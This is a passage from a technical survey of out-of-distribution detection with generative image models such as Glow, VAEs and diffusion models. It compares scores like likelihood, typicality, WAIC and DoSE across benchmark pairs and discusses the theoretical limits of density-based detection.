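Heng and colleagues removed this cue by shrinking the larger photographs to 32×32 before enlarging both sets to 64×64, so that both are equally blurry. The table gives the AUROC of their score under each procedure, using a model trained on ImageNet.

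| Pair | Resized directly to 64×64 | Both sets brought to 32×32 first |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.999 | 0.502 |
| CIFAR-10 → Textures (photographs of surfaces) | 0.999 | 0.841 |
| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.807 |
| SVHN → CelebA | 1.000 | 0.964 |
| CelebA → SVHN | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| Mean of all 12 pairs | 0.942 | 0.850 |

On CIFAR-10 → CelebA, the score fell from near perfect to chance, although the model and the content of the images stayed the same. On CIFAR-10 → SVHN, the score did not change, because the images in both datasets are originally the same size.

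Blur from enlargement cannot explain the original DoSE results, because Morningstar and colleagues worked at 32×32. But shrinking an image also leaves traces. Averaging neighbouring pixels makes the image smooth, while keeping only every fifth pixel makes it jagged. Dauncey and colleagues warn that results can vary greatly with the resizing algorithm. Such traces may also explain how DoSE distinguished faces from their mirror images.

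### The same two datasets in the other direction

Either dataset in a pair can be the training set, but authors often report only one direction. The complexity correction, which subtracts the length of the compressed image file from the negative log-likelihood, was first shown to work on models trained on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Two groups have since tested it using each of CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA as both the training set and the outlier set. Bomatter and colleagues used PNG compression and flow matching, and Heng and colleagues used a diffusion model.

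| Pair | Raw, Bomatter and colleagues | Corrected, Bomatter and colleagues | Raw, Heng and colleagues | Corrected, Heng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.105 | 0.782 | 0.091 | 0.921 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 | 0.990 | 0.080 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.496 | 0.615 | 0.574 | 0.516 |
| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 | 0.814 | 0.485 |
| SVHN → CelebA | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.999 | 0.028 |
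| CelebA → SVHN | 0.179 | 0.077 | 0.105 | 0.972 |

Both groups confirm the improvement on CIFAR-10 → SVHN, the pair that made the correction look good, but they agree on little else. On CelebA → SVHN, for example, one group measured 0.077 and the other 0.972.

In the last column, the AUROCs for the two directions of each dataset pair add up to almost exactly 1: 0.921 and 0.080, 0.516 and 0.485, 0.028 and 0.972. This happens when a score does not depend on the training data. If house numbers rank above photographs 92% of the time whichever set the model trained on, the AUROC is 0.92 when house numbers are the outliers and 0.08 when photographs are. In this version of the score, the compressed length must have dominated the likelihood, as it would if the two were in different units, so the score measured little more than how simple an image is.

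Averaging the two directions is therefore a quick check on any score, because a score that ignores its training data averages 0.5, however well it does in one direction. The table applies this check to the 2026 results. The last column is Bomatter and colleagues' own score, which tests whether the latent code looks like Gaussian noise.

| Datasets, mean of both directions | Raw likelihood | Complexity correction | Typicality | DoSE | Noise test |
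|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| SVHN and CelebA | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 and CelebA | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.79 |

Typicality and DoSE clearly outperform the likelihood when SVHN is one of the two datasets, but do slightly worse than the likelihood when the pair is CIFAR-10 and CelebA.

In the flow-matching rerun, the complexity correction made CelebA → SVHN worse. This is surprising because house numbers are simple images, and the correction should make simple images look more suspicious. One possible reason is that the correction narrowed the gap between the two sets' average scores but reduced the spread within each set by a larger factor, and the AUROC depends on the ratio of gap to spread. Suppose the negative log-likelihoods of house numbers average 0.6 bits per dimension below those of faces, with a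 standard deviation of 0.46 in both sets. The AUROC is then 0.18. If the correction halves the gap to 0.3 but cuts the standard deviation to 0.15, because likelihood and file size vary together within each set, the AUROC falls to 0.08.

### Background models and the brightness of faces

The background model in the likelihood ratio trains on corrupted copies of the training data, and the choice of corruption is a guess about what the background is. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) tested how much the method depends on that guess by varying the brightness of the outliers. They trained VAEs on CIFAR-10, used CelebA faces as outliers, and scaled their brightness from a fifth of the original to almost double.

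| Score | Brightness 0.2× | 0.6× | 1× | 1.4× | 1.8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, background model trained on randomly replaced pixels | 0.010 | 0.205 | 0.333 | 0.721 | 0.870 |
| Ratio, background model trained on Gaussian-blurred images | 0.941 | 0.657 | 0.458 | 0.019 | 0.004 |
| Their own gradient-based score | 0.954 | 0.818 | 0.778 | 0.928 | 0.976 |

The background model that uses blurring works on dark faces but fails on bright ones, and the one that uses random replacement does the reverse, so testing on only one kind of face would give a misleading comparison. Choi, Yoon and colleagues point out that neither kind of damage changes an image's overall brightness, so we should not expect the background model to cancel the effect of brightness.

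The experiment puts the likelihood ratio at a disadvantage. Its inventors got their best results with the autoregressive PixelCNN++, and the VAE version here scored only 0.050 on CIFAR-10 → SVHN, against about 0.93 for the original. But the ratio's scores also varied widely across datasets with Glow. When Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, the ratio scored 0.832 on photographs of scenes, 0.002 on MNIST digits and 0.001 on images of one constant colour.

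### Pairs that are too easy or have no right answer

Benchmarks also include random noise, which nearly every score detects. In the DoSE paper, all five methods reached 1.000 on both kinds of noise with each Glow model. There are exceptions with VAEs. WAIC did worse than a single VAE on noise, and Choi, Yoon and colleagues measured only 0.172 for the complexity correction on noise with a VAE trained on CIFAR-10. The correction did badly because a compressor cannot shorten noise, and the long file lowers the score. The noise test is worth running because a detector that misses noise has a serious fault, but it cannot separate the detectors that pass.

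CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 is at the other extreme. Heng and colleagues list 15 results on this pair from a wide range of generative methods, and 13 of them lie between 0.50 and 0.62. The exceptions are the complexity correction with Glow, at 0.736, and a model trained to assign an energy to each image, at 0.83. A person could learn to tell the classes of the two datasets apart, so the low scores are a real failure. The right behaviour on CIFAR-10 → ImageNet is less clear. Dauncey and colleagues argue that no meaningful boundary in content separates the two collections, and they question whether a model trained on one should reject the other.

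No boundary separates mirrored photographs from the originals, so the ideal AUROC is about 0.5. A person can often recognise mirrored digits as wrong. On these, the raw likelihood of the VAE in the DoSE paper reached an AUROC of 0.839, compared with 0.760 for DoSE.

These tests affect the average ranks that papers use as a summary. For example, Morningstar and colleagues trained a Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on four other image collections (CIFAR-100, CelebA, SVHN and ImageNet), two kinds of noise, and mirrored and upside-down CIFAR-10 images. The table ranks the five methods on each test, giving tied methods the same rank, and averages the ranks with and without the four noise and flipped-image tests.

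| Method | Mean rank, four collections | Mean rank, all eight tests | Mean AUROC, four collections | Mean AUROC, all eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoSE (KDE) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.858 | 0.809 |
| WAIC | 2.50 | 2.38 | 0.618 | 0.685 |
| Typicality | 3.50 | 3.13 | 0.755 | 0.753 |
| Likelihood ratio | 3.50 | 2.50 | 0.573 | 0.662 |
| Raw likelihood | 3.75 | 2.63 | 0.573 | 0.662 |

The raw likelihood ranks last on the four collections. With all eight tests it moves ahead of typicality, which becomes last. All methods tie on noise, so the change comes from the mirrored and upside-down images. On mirrored photographs, typicality comes fourth because it scored 0.500, the ideal value, and the likelihood scored 0.501. In a table of ranks, this difference of 0.001 counts as much as a difference of 0.8 on house numbers. DoSE stays first either way, but its lead over the raw likelihood in mean AUROC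 falls from 0.285 to 0.147.

The choice of pairs can also change which method ranks first. Heng and colleagues report a mean AUROC of 0.931 for the best version of their score and 0.928 for DoSE, whose figures match those of the SVM version in the 2020 paper. But their mean covers 12 pairs and DoSE's covers nine, because the 2020 paper did not test on photographs of surfaces. On the nine shared pairs, their score averages 0.918, below DoSE's 0.928. The comparison also sets results on their carefully resized images against results on another group's images.

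Pooling outliers from many sources has the same problem as averaging. Choi, Yoon and colleagues built an "overall" outlier set with 1,000 images from each of ten sources. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, seven of the ten are digits, letters and other characters, clothing, noise, or constant colours. With a VAE, their score reached 0.918 on this mixture but averaged 0.737 on the three sources of colour photographs (0.907 on house numbers, 0.778 on faces and 0.526 on scenes).

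### Corrupted versions of the same photographs

CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 images with 19 artificial corruptions, avoids some of these difficulties. The images match the training data in content and original size, so a detector cannot succeed by picking up differences in subject or dataset preparation. Bomatter and colleagues pooled all severity levels for each corruption and averaged the AUROC over the 19 corruptions. The table also gives the average without the four that add random noise.

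| Score | All 19 corruptions | Without the four noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Typicality | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| DoSE | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Noise test (Bomatter and colleagues) | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The methods rank in the same order as on the dataset pairs, but DoSE's advantage over typicality is larger here, at 0.09. The likelihood averaged 0.59. It scored 1.00 on all four noise corruptions, but only about 0.20 on Gaussian blur, zoom blur and reduced contrast, and 0.26 on motion blur, where it tended to rank corrupted images as more normal than clean ones. Blurring an image or reducing its contrast makes it simpler, which raises its likelihood, consistent with the variance argument of Nalisnick and colleagues.

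DoSE detects most kinds of blur, scoring 0.82 on Gaussian blur, but it scores 0.49 on fog and 0.53 on elastic distortion, which bends the image slightly. The noise test is better on 11 of the 19 corruptions, DoSE is better on seven, and they tie on one. Those who expect faded or over-saturated images might still prefer DoSE.

These results don't show how well the scores detect new kinds of object. A blurred image of a dog still shows a dog, and in some applications a detector should accept it.

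### Simple images still look suspicious

A two-sided test is meant to catch outliers with unusually high likelihood, but the training data also contains images with very high likelihood. Some CIFAR-10 test images have plain backgrounds, such as an aeroplane against an empty sky, and their likelihood is even higher than that of house numbers.

Bomatter and colleagues examined the most suspicious images under each score on CIFAR-10 → SVHN. The 150 images with the lowest likelihood were all CIFAR-10 photographs, and the 150 most suspicious by typicality were mostly simple CIFAR-10 photographs. DoSE made some of the same errors, since log-likelihood is one of its three statistics, and most of its top 150 were also CIFAR-10 photographs. A random draw of 150 images from the full test sets, which contain 26,032 house numbers and 10,000 photographs, would include about 108 house numbers.

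A score can have an AUROC of about 0.8 and still be unsuitable for a user who can tolerate few false alarms. At the strict threshold such a user needs, most alarms from typicality and DoSE would be false. The noise test was the only score whose top 150 images were mostly house numbers.

Morningstar and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2020. In their tests, typicality's false alarms were photographs with either uniform or noisy backgrounds, which have the highest and lowest likelihoods. DoSE seemed to flag images with strong colour contrast.

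Bomatter and colleagues measured the bias directly by plotting each score against the PNG file size of CIFAR-10 images, using the model trained on CIFAR-10. Although every image was in-distribution, the likelihood, typicality and DoSE scores all varied strongly with file size, while the noise test score did not.

This bias makes the benchmark results depend on how complex the outliers are compared with the training images. House numbers are simpler than CIFAR-10's varied photographs, so a score that flags simple images does well on CIFAR-10 → SVHN. Faces at 32×32 are closer to CIFAR-10 in likelihood, so flagging simple images doesn't help detect them, and typicality and DoSE fall below 0.5.

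### Choosing settings after seeing the outliers

Researchers who try several settings for a detector and keep the one that works best on the test outliers will overestimate how well the detector works on other outliers. Suppose ten variants of a method all have a true AUROC of 0.80 on a dataset pair, and their scores vary by chance between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.03. The best of the ten will score about 0.85 on average.

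Choi and Jang openly report retraining the WAIC ensemble with β = 0.1 after the first one failed on digits. Gains often depend on the choice of dataset pair in less obvious ways. Heng and colleagues tried four datasets for training their single diffusion model and recommend CelebA, which gave the best results. Its mean AUROC was 0.931, compared with 0.838 to 0.853 for the others. But half of their 12 pairs include CelebA as training data or outliers. On the other six pairs, the CelebA model averages 0.883 and the CIFAR-10 model 0.888.

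Testing on outliers also shaped the score. An earlier version used a single statistic, the length of a vector, and scored exactly 0.500 on CIFAR-10 images with inverted pixel values, because reversing every sign leaves the length unchanged. The version with six statistics keeps the signs and scores 0.994 on these images, but with the ImageNet model it does worse than the single statistic on CIFAR-10 → SVHN (0.856 against 0.965).

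Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a test design that makes this kind of tuning visible. It uses three datasets instead of two:

1. Train the model on a source dataset, such as CIFAR-10.
2. Choose the threshold and any other settings using one set of outliers, such as MNIST.
3. Measure accuracy on a different set of outliers, such as photographs of scenes.
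4. Repeat for every possible combination and average.

Accuracy is measured on equal numbers of genuine images and outliers, so guessing gives 50%. An ordinary classifier trained to separate the source dataset from one set of outliers was almost perfect on new images from the same two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% on a third dataset. Methods with more adjustable parts generally lost more accuracy on the third dataset than simple ones did.

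Most of the 13 or so methods in the comparison rely on labelled training images. The one that thresholds the likelihood from a generative model (PixelCNN++) did poorly and in some settings was worse than guessing. No method was reliable on larger images, where even the best averaged less than 80%.

Typicality and DoSE need no outliers to set a threshold, so a researcher can skip step 2 and test them directly on every other dataset. The likelihood ratio does need step 2, and Ren and colleagues chose its mutation rate on different outliers from those in the final test. The test of the WAIC ensemble would have been fairer if β had been chosen on letters, for example, and the result then reported on digits.

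Separating the outliers within one paper doesn't remove the influence of what researchers already know from earlier papers. CIFAR-10 → SVHN has been the standard example of the likelihood's failure since 2018, and a new score that failed on it would have been hard to publish. The complexity correction works on that pair in both reruns and fails on most of the others. Dauncey and colleagues raise the same concern about selective reporting and settings tuned to particular outliers, so they published the result for every pair they tested.

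## Can any of these scores be guaranteed to detect outliers?

With enough held-out training images, a user can set a threshold on any score that flags about 1% of genuine inputs. The share of outliers this threshold catches depends on the outliers, and the user has none to test on. Theorists have asked whether a good enough score or model could still guarantee anything about that share.

### Every score fails on some outliers

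*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proved that no score is guaranteed to do better than chance on every kind of outlier. This holds for any function φ(x) of the input x, even when P, the distribution of genuine inputs, is known exactly. For every such score there are distributions Q, different from P, on which the detection rate equals the false alarm rate at every threshold, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

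The proof constructs Q from P. We can draw an input from P by first drawing a score from its distribution under P, then drawing one of the inputs with that score. Q keeps the first step but changes the second, for instance by always drawing from the same half of those inputs. P and Q then differ but have the same distribution of scores, so no threshold on the score can separate them.

This works whenever many inputs share a score, which is always the case with images. A Glow model that averages 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 needs about 10,600 bits per image, so it spreads its probability over roughly 2^10,600 images, while a double-precision score can take at most 2^64 values.

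Zhang and colleagues illustrate the result with a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, whose log-density depends only on distance from the origin. Moving every sample to the diagonal without changing its distance, so that (3, 4) becomes (3.54, 3.54), leaves the log-densities unchanged. A likelihood detector therefore performs at chance, even though all the outliers (the moved samples) lie on one line. The typicality test fails too, because it uses only the log-density. A detector that checks whether the two coordinates are equal would catch all of these outliers but miss most others.

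The theorem covers both WAIC and DoSE, because WAIC is a fixed function of the image once the ensemble's five models are trained, and DoSE also reduces each image to a single number. A score that needs no outlier data still makes an assumption about outliers through its choice of statistic. WAIC works if separately trained models disagree more about outliers, and DoSE works if outliers have rare values on its statistics. Neither held-out images nor DoSE's bound can confirm these assumptions.

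The theorem is a weaker objection than it seems, because its definition of outliers includes some very odd distributions. Q could consist entirely of ordinary photographs, chosen so that their scores have the same distribution as the training data's scores. A detector should not flag those photographs. A guarantee might still be possible for outliers that are clearly separate from the training data.

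*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows how much separation between genuine inputs and outliers makes detection learnable. Assuming that no input can be both is not enough, because even after 50,000 training photographs, any new image could still be either. Detection becomes learnable if outliers always lie more than some known distance τ from genuine inputs. A detector can then accept everything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. This rule never accepts an outlier, and its false alarm rate approaches zero as the training set grows.

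Detection is also learnable if there is a limit on how sharply the density of either distribution can change. But no fixed number of examples is enough for every distribution unless the region of genuine inputs has a bounded size, and even then the number can be enormous in thousands of dimensions. The distance rule doesn't use a generative model, and nobody knows τ for photographs and house numbers.

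### Rescaling the data changes the ranking

Perfect knowledge of the density does not settle the matter for another reason, which Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, set out. They start from a principle: with unlimited data and a perfect model, the verdict on an input should stay the same under any continuous, invertible change in how we write the input down. Density breaks this principle. If y = f(x), then

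density of y = density of x / |f′(x)|

so stretching part of the scale lowers the density there, and squeezing it raises the density.

Suppose a sensor returns readings between 0 and 1, with 98% spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and the other 2% spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The density is 1.96 in the lower half and 0.04 in the upper half. We then stretch the part of the scale between 0.20 and 0.25 by a factor of 49, squeeze the upper half by a factor of 49, and leave the rest alone. This change is exactly reversible, so no information is lost. The last two columns give the typicality score of a single reading.

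| Reading | Density, old scale | Density, new scale | Typicality score, old scale | Typicality score, new scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (common) | 1.96 | 1.96 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| 0.22 (common) | 1.96 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 3.51 |
| 0.80 (rare) | 0.04 | 1.96 | 3.81 | 0.38 |

On the new scale, both the density and the typicality test flag the common reading 0.22 and accept the rare reading 0.80. On a third scale, where we replace each reading by the share of readings below it, the density is 1 everywhere and every typicality score is zero, so neither score can distinguish common readings from rare ones.

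The same trick works in any number of dimensions, and Le Lan and Dinh proved two stronger results. Rescaling a single coordinate can give every input practically any chosen density. In two or more dimensions, one can also swap the densities of a chosen inlier and a chosen outlier without changing the overall distribution. The second result matters for normalizing flows, because the mapped data can form a standard Gaussian without this determining which inputs are mapped to its ordinary regions.

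The most concrete example uses ordinary pixel values. Nearly all pixels in an image are close to black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. The black pixels are spread over a volume of colour space 1,000 times as large as the white ones, so black and white have the same density. A person would pick out the white pixels as anomalies, but tests based on density or typicality flag only the dark grey ones.

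As Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge, nobody designs an image format to fool a detector. But camera sensors, film and resizing software all impose a scale that people chose for other reasons. Digital images partly avoid this problem because they have a finite number of possible values. Relabelling those values invertibly leaves their probabilities unchanged, and only rounding or merging them differently would alter the result.

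### Which scores survive rescaling?

Suppose we re-encode the images and convert the trained models to match, without retraining. Every log-likelihood then shifts by an amount that depends on the image but not on the model, as in the colour example of Dauncey and colleagues. From this we can work out how the scores in the earlier sections change.

| Score | Effect of re-encoding | Same ranking? |
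|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, typicality | Shifts by a different amount for each image | No |
| WAIC | The mean shifts and the variance stays the same | No |
| Variance alone, or the weight-based score D | The shift is the same for every model and cancels | Yes |
| DoSE with Glow | The Gaussian term stays the same, but the volume term and the log-likelihood shift | No |
| DoSE with a VAE | The rate and the encoder's statistics stay the same, but the distortion and the log-likelihood shift | No |
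| Likelihood ratio with a background model | The shift cancels | Yes |
| Complexity correction | The shift cancels only if the compressor still reads the original pixels | Depends |
| Likelihood regret | The shift cancels | Yes |
| Gradients with respect to the parameters | The shift drops out | Yes |
| Noise tests on a flow's latent code | The code stays the same | Yes |

Dauncey and colleagues proved the gradient case for their layer-by-layer norms and cite Le Lan and Dinh's principle as a reason to use them.

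A score can pass this test without being good. A constant score passes, and so does the variance across models, although it failed in two repeats with Glow. The noise tests have a separate weakness, because their results depend on which of many equally good flows training happens to reach. Rotating a flow's whole latent space changes neither lengths nor volumes, so the likelihood of every image stays the same. But for any given code, however noise-like, some rotation puts all its length in a single coordinate, and the tests would flag the rotated code.

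### Would a perfect model fail in the same way?

Researchers also disagree about what goes wrong on CIFAR-10 → SVHN, and their explanations support different kinds of score. Nalisnick and colleagues argued in 2019 that house numbers lie in regions of high density that hold almost no probability. If so, the likelihood would fail even for a model that fits well, and the remedy is a two-sided test such as typicality or DoSE. They also showed that typicality fails to detect outliers whose typical set lies inside the model's. This risk grows with the model's entropy, because higher entropy means a larger typical set.

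Zhang and colleagues reject this explanation if it is a claim about the true data distribution. For house numbers to have a high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10, they would have to be possible draws from it, and nobody expects to get a house number from CIFAR-10, even after infinitely many draws. If the two datasets don't overlap, the true density of house numbers is zero, and a model that matched the true distribution would separate the datasets perfectly by likelihood alone. The failure must then come from estimation error.

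They also consider the typical set an arbitrary choice. For 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, the typical set contains the sequences with about 75 heads and leaves out the sequence of 100 heads. But the sequence of 100 heads is 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, times more probable than any particular sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one of those sequences with 100 heads gives a set of the same size with a slightly higher total probability, so the size and probability of the typical set do not explain why 100 heads should count as an outlier.

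Zhang and colleagues admit that nobody can test whether the datasets overlap. Le Lan and Dinh point out that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the photographs makes the density positive everywhere, but it is tiny far from the photographs. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level, and a house number differs from the nearest original photograph by 50 levels in each of its 3,072 values. Its log-density is then about 3.8 million nats below that of a typical noisy photograph. Glow assigns house numbers a log-density about 2,290 nats above that of the photographs, so overlap of this kind cannot explain the failure.

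A model can generate good images and still assign higher probability to outliers than to genuine inputs. Zhang and colleagues give an example with a million equally likely genuine inputs and 10,000 outliers that never occur. If a model moves just over 1% of its probability to the outliers, each outlier becomes more probable than each genuine input. The average loss on genuine inputs rises by only 0.01 nats, from 13.8155 to 13.8255. With 100 outliers, the same reversal raises the loss by only 0.0001 nats. Training and held-out likelihood barely change, and the model would rarely generate an outlier.

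Their experiment with PixelCNN++ supports this view. When they added a penalty on the density of outliers, the model's likelihood on genuine images did not get worse. So there are models that fit equally well without assigning high density to outliers, but ordinary training does not find them. Song, Song and Ermon had already blamed misspecified models in 2019, using a toy example in which the best-fitting Gaussian peaks at a value that is very atypical of the data.

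However, detection does not reliably improve as generative models fit the data better. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained flows detect outliers at least as well as fully trained ones, and mostly better, especially when the outliers differ from the training data in content. Wang and colleagues got good results from their white noise test with models whose likelihood fails, and concluded that the failure is not clear evidence of a badly calibrated model. Neither finding refutes the estimation account, because held-out likelihood barely reflects errors in tiny regions.

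If estimation error is the cause, typicality and DoSE compensate for a known bias, which is how Zhang and colleagues interpret them. Estimation error would also be a reason to use ensembles. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato proposed scoring disagreement between models because a single trained network represents only one of the many parameter settings that fit the data. But disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the models share, such as Glow's tendency to assign high likelihood to simple images.

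### Entropy and simple images

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, split the average log-likelihood into two parts. For a model p_θ and inputs from any distribution Q,

average log p_θ under Q = −KL(Q ‖ p_θ) − H(Q)

The KL divergence measures how badly the model fits Q, and H(Q) is the entropy of Q. As an invented example, suppose CIFAR-10 has an entropy of 7,200 nats and a divergence of 40, while SVHN has an entropy of 3,500 and a divergence of 1,500. The average log-likelihoods are then −7,240 and −5,000, similar to those in the WAIC example. The model fits SVHN far worse but still assigns it the higher likelihood, because SVHN's lower entropy outweighs the worse fit.

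This account justifies likelihood ratios, because subtracting the log-likelihood of a background model r cancels the entropy H(Q) and leaves an average log ratio of KL(Q ‖ r) − KL(Q ‖ p_θ). Typicality corrects only for the entropy of the training data, so it could completely miss outliers with an entropy of 6,240 and a divergence of 1,000, which would have the same average log-likelihood as CIFAR-10 above.

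Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that this explanation is incomplete. If the model were perfect and the datasets did not overlap, the divergence for outliers would be infinite, and no difference in entropy could offset it. So a poor fit must be part of the explanation. They also did not compare the two terms experimentally, because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

Kim and Yoon tested the idea in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) by adding Gaussian noise to SVHN images, which raises their entropy, and scoring them with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC rose steadily with the noise and came close to 1 once the noise's standard deviation passed about 0.01. But noise also makes the images fit the model worse, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two terms.

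A deployed detector can't add noise only to the outliers. Kim and Yoon therefore use a network pretrained on ImageNet to measure how similar each image is to the training data, and add more noise to the less similar ones. This reaches an AUROC of 0.992 on CIFAR-10 → SVHN, but the similarity score alone reaches 0.995, so the flow adds nothing on this pair. A variant that gave the flow only noise, in an amount set by the similarity score, performed about as well. Kim and Yoon take this as a sign that entropy, more than content, determines a flow's likelihood.

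Their comparison of older scores is more useful for choosing between explanations because it uses the same residual flow on five pairs of datasets, testing each pair in both directions.

| Score | Mean AUROC over ten pairs | Lowest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | 0.61 | 0.016 (CelebA → SVHN) |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.69 | 0.087 (MNIST → Fashion-MNIST) |
| Complexity correction | 0.77 | 0.341 (MNIST → Fashion-MNIST) |
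| Typicality | 0.84 | 0.363 (CIFAR-10 → CelebA) |
| Several statistics, fitted with a Gaussian mixture | 0.86 | 0.405 (CIFAR-10 → CelebA) |

The likelihood ratio and the complexity correction both cancel the entropy but do worse than typicality, so entropy is not the whole problem. This is mainly because they worsen detection on dataset pairs where the raw likelihood already works. With the entropy cancelled, the score depends on how well the background model fits the outliers, which nothing in the training controls.

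### Thin regions of high density

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, attribute the high density of simple images to their low dimension. An image has thousands of values, but the number of independent ways it can vary locally, called its local intrinsic dimension, is far smaller. A model can put a very high density on a thin region and still give it almost no probability.

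They illustrate this with a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The main one is wide in two directions and very thin in the third, while the other is wide in only one direction and holds a small share δ of the probability. If the wide directions have a standard deviation of 1, the thin ones 0.0001, and δ is 0.001, the density at the centre of the small Gaussian is ten times as high as at the centre of the main one, even though only one sample in 1,000 comes from the small Gaussian.

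The matching score uses two thresholds to flag an image if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its intrinsic dimension is low. For a flow, Kamkari and colleagues estimate the dimension by counting the directions in which the network stretches space by more than a small cutoff, which they set using the training data. The AUROC rose from 0.063 to 0.936 on CIFAR-10 → SVHN and from 0.073 to 0.951 on Fashion-MNIST → MNIST. It rose only from 0.391 to 0.655 on CIFAR-10 → CelebA, where most scores do poorly.

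These numbers are not quite comparable with the others. Many pairs of thresholds can give a two-threshold detector the same false alarm rate, and these numbers use the pair with the best detection rate at each false alarm rate. Finding that pair requires outliers. Using the best pair also means that the score can never do worse than the likelihood, because switching off the dimension threshold leaves only the likelihood. On SVHN → CIFAR-10, both score 0.987.

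Kamkari and colleagues object to the estimation account because their flows give outliers higher density than the flows' own samples, which fit the model by definition. This shows that a region can have high density and low probability in the model, but not that the true distribution of photographs has such regions. Zhang and colleagues describe almost the same situation, a small region with too much density, as an error. Both groups assume that the datasets do not overlap, but they disagree about whether to correct the score or the model. According to earlier work that Kamkari and colleagues cite, the misplaced density falls on house numbers because flows learn local correlations between pixels, which house numbers also have.

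### Do these scores answer the right question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that common detectors do not measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. Most of the paper is about classifiers. A classifier's confidence measures how strongly it favors one label over the others, so a network trained on cars and trucks can label a dog a truck with high confidence.

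The argument does extend to generative models. A user wants the probability that x is an outlier, which by Bayes' rule depends on the ratio q(x)/p(x), where q is the density of the outliers and p is the density of the genuine inputs. A generative model supplies only p(x). Li, Lu and colleagues take genuine inputs from a Gaussian with mean 0 and outliers from a Gaussian with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The perfect model of the genuine inputs reaches an AUROC of 0.855. A model whose mean is far too low fits the genuine inputs badly but reaches 0.921, because it gives larger values higher outlier scores.

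A similar conflict appeared in trained networks. Among normalizing flows of different sizes trained on CelebA, detection of CIFAR-10 images eventually got worse as the likelihood improved. A large diffusion model trained on ImageNet was very poor at detecting photographs of textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately although it had never trained on them.

Li, Lu and colleagues' criticism of typicality also applies to DoSE, though they did not test DoSE or WAIC themselves. A test in the DoSE paper showed that whether the origin of a Gaussian looks unusual depends on the quantity measured, so someone has to decide which quantities matter. DoSE uses several at once, so a bad choice does less harm, but someone still has to choose them.

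They make a separate argument against ensembles of classifiers, which also applies fairly strongly to WAIC. Disagreement between models reflects a shortage of data, so it should shrink as the training set grows, even though outliers remain just as different from the training data. In the Gaussian calculation for WAIC, the variance at distance r was r²/n, so it falls a hundredfold when each model trains on a hundred times as many samples. Deep networks may keep disagreeing for other reasons, such as unstable training.

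Likelihood ratios come closest to addressing the right question, because they use the background model in place of q. In the Gaussian example, a ratio with the correct q reaches the best possible AUROC, 0.921, without distorting the model of the genuine inputs. But if the user guesses that outliers lie around −2 when they lie around 2, the ratio's AUROC falls to 0.079. The plain likelihood has an AUROC of 0.855 whichever guess the user makes.

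## Do the scores help on data other than small images, and what do they cost?

The WAIC paper includes one test on data other than images. Choi and colleagues trained VAEs on normal transactions from a public credit card dataset, then scored 492 frauds and 492 normal transactions. For comparison, they trained a classifier on both kinds.

| Detector | AUROC | False alarm rate when catching 95% of frauds | False alarms among the 492 normal transactions |
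|---|---|---|---|
| Single VAE | 0.946 | 15.7% | 77 |
| WAIC | 0.947 | 15.2% | 75 |
| Classifier trained on frauds | 0.991 | 4.0% | 20 |

The ensemble avoided about two false alarms. On a test of this size, an AUROC near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.007, so a gain of 0.001 is no evidence that the ensemble helped. The single VAE already gave most frauds a lower likelihood than normal transactions, so the variance had no reversed ranking to correct.

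The classifier's lead would probably be smaller in practice, because it trained on the same kinds of fraud it was tested on, and thieves may invent new kinds. The public dataset contains only 492 frauds among 284,807 transactions. If the test used all 492, the classifier had already trained on some of them, unless the group rotated which frauds were used for training.

### Why the likelihood seldom fails on tables

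Card transactions are an example of tabular data, where each row is an input and each column is a feature, such as an amount or a blood value. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested plain likelihood on all 47 tables in ADBench, a public benchmark for outlier detection. They trained a simple normalizing flow on half of the normal rows in each table and tested it on the other half and all the outliers. They also ran 13 other detectors, from nearest-neighbour methods to recent neural networks.

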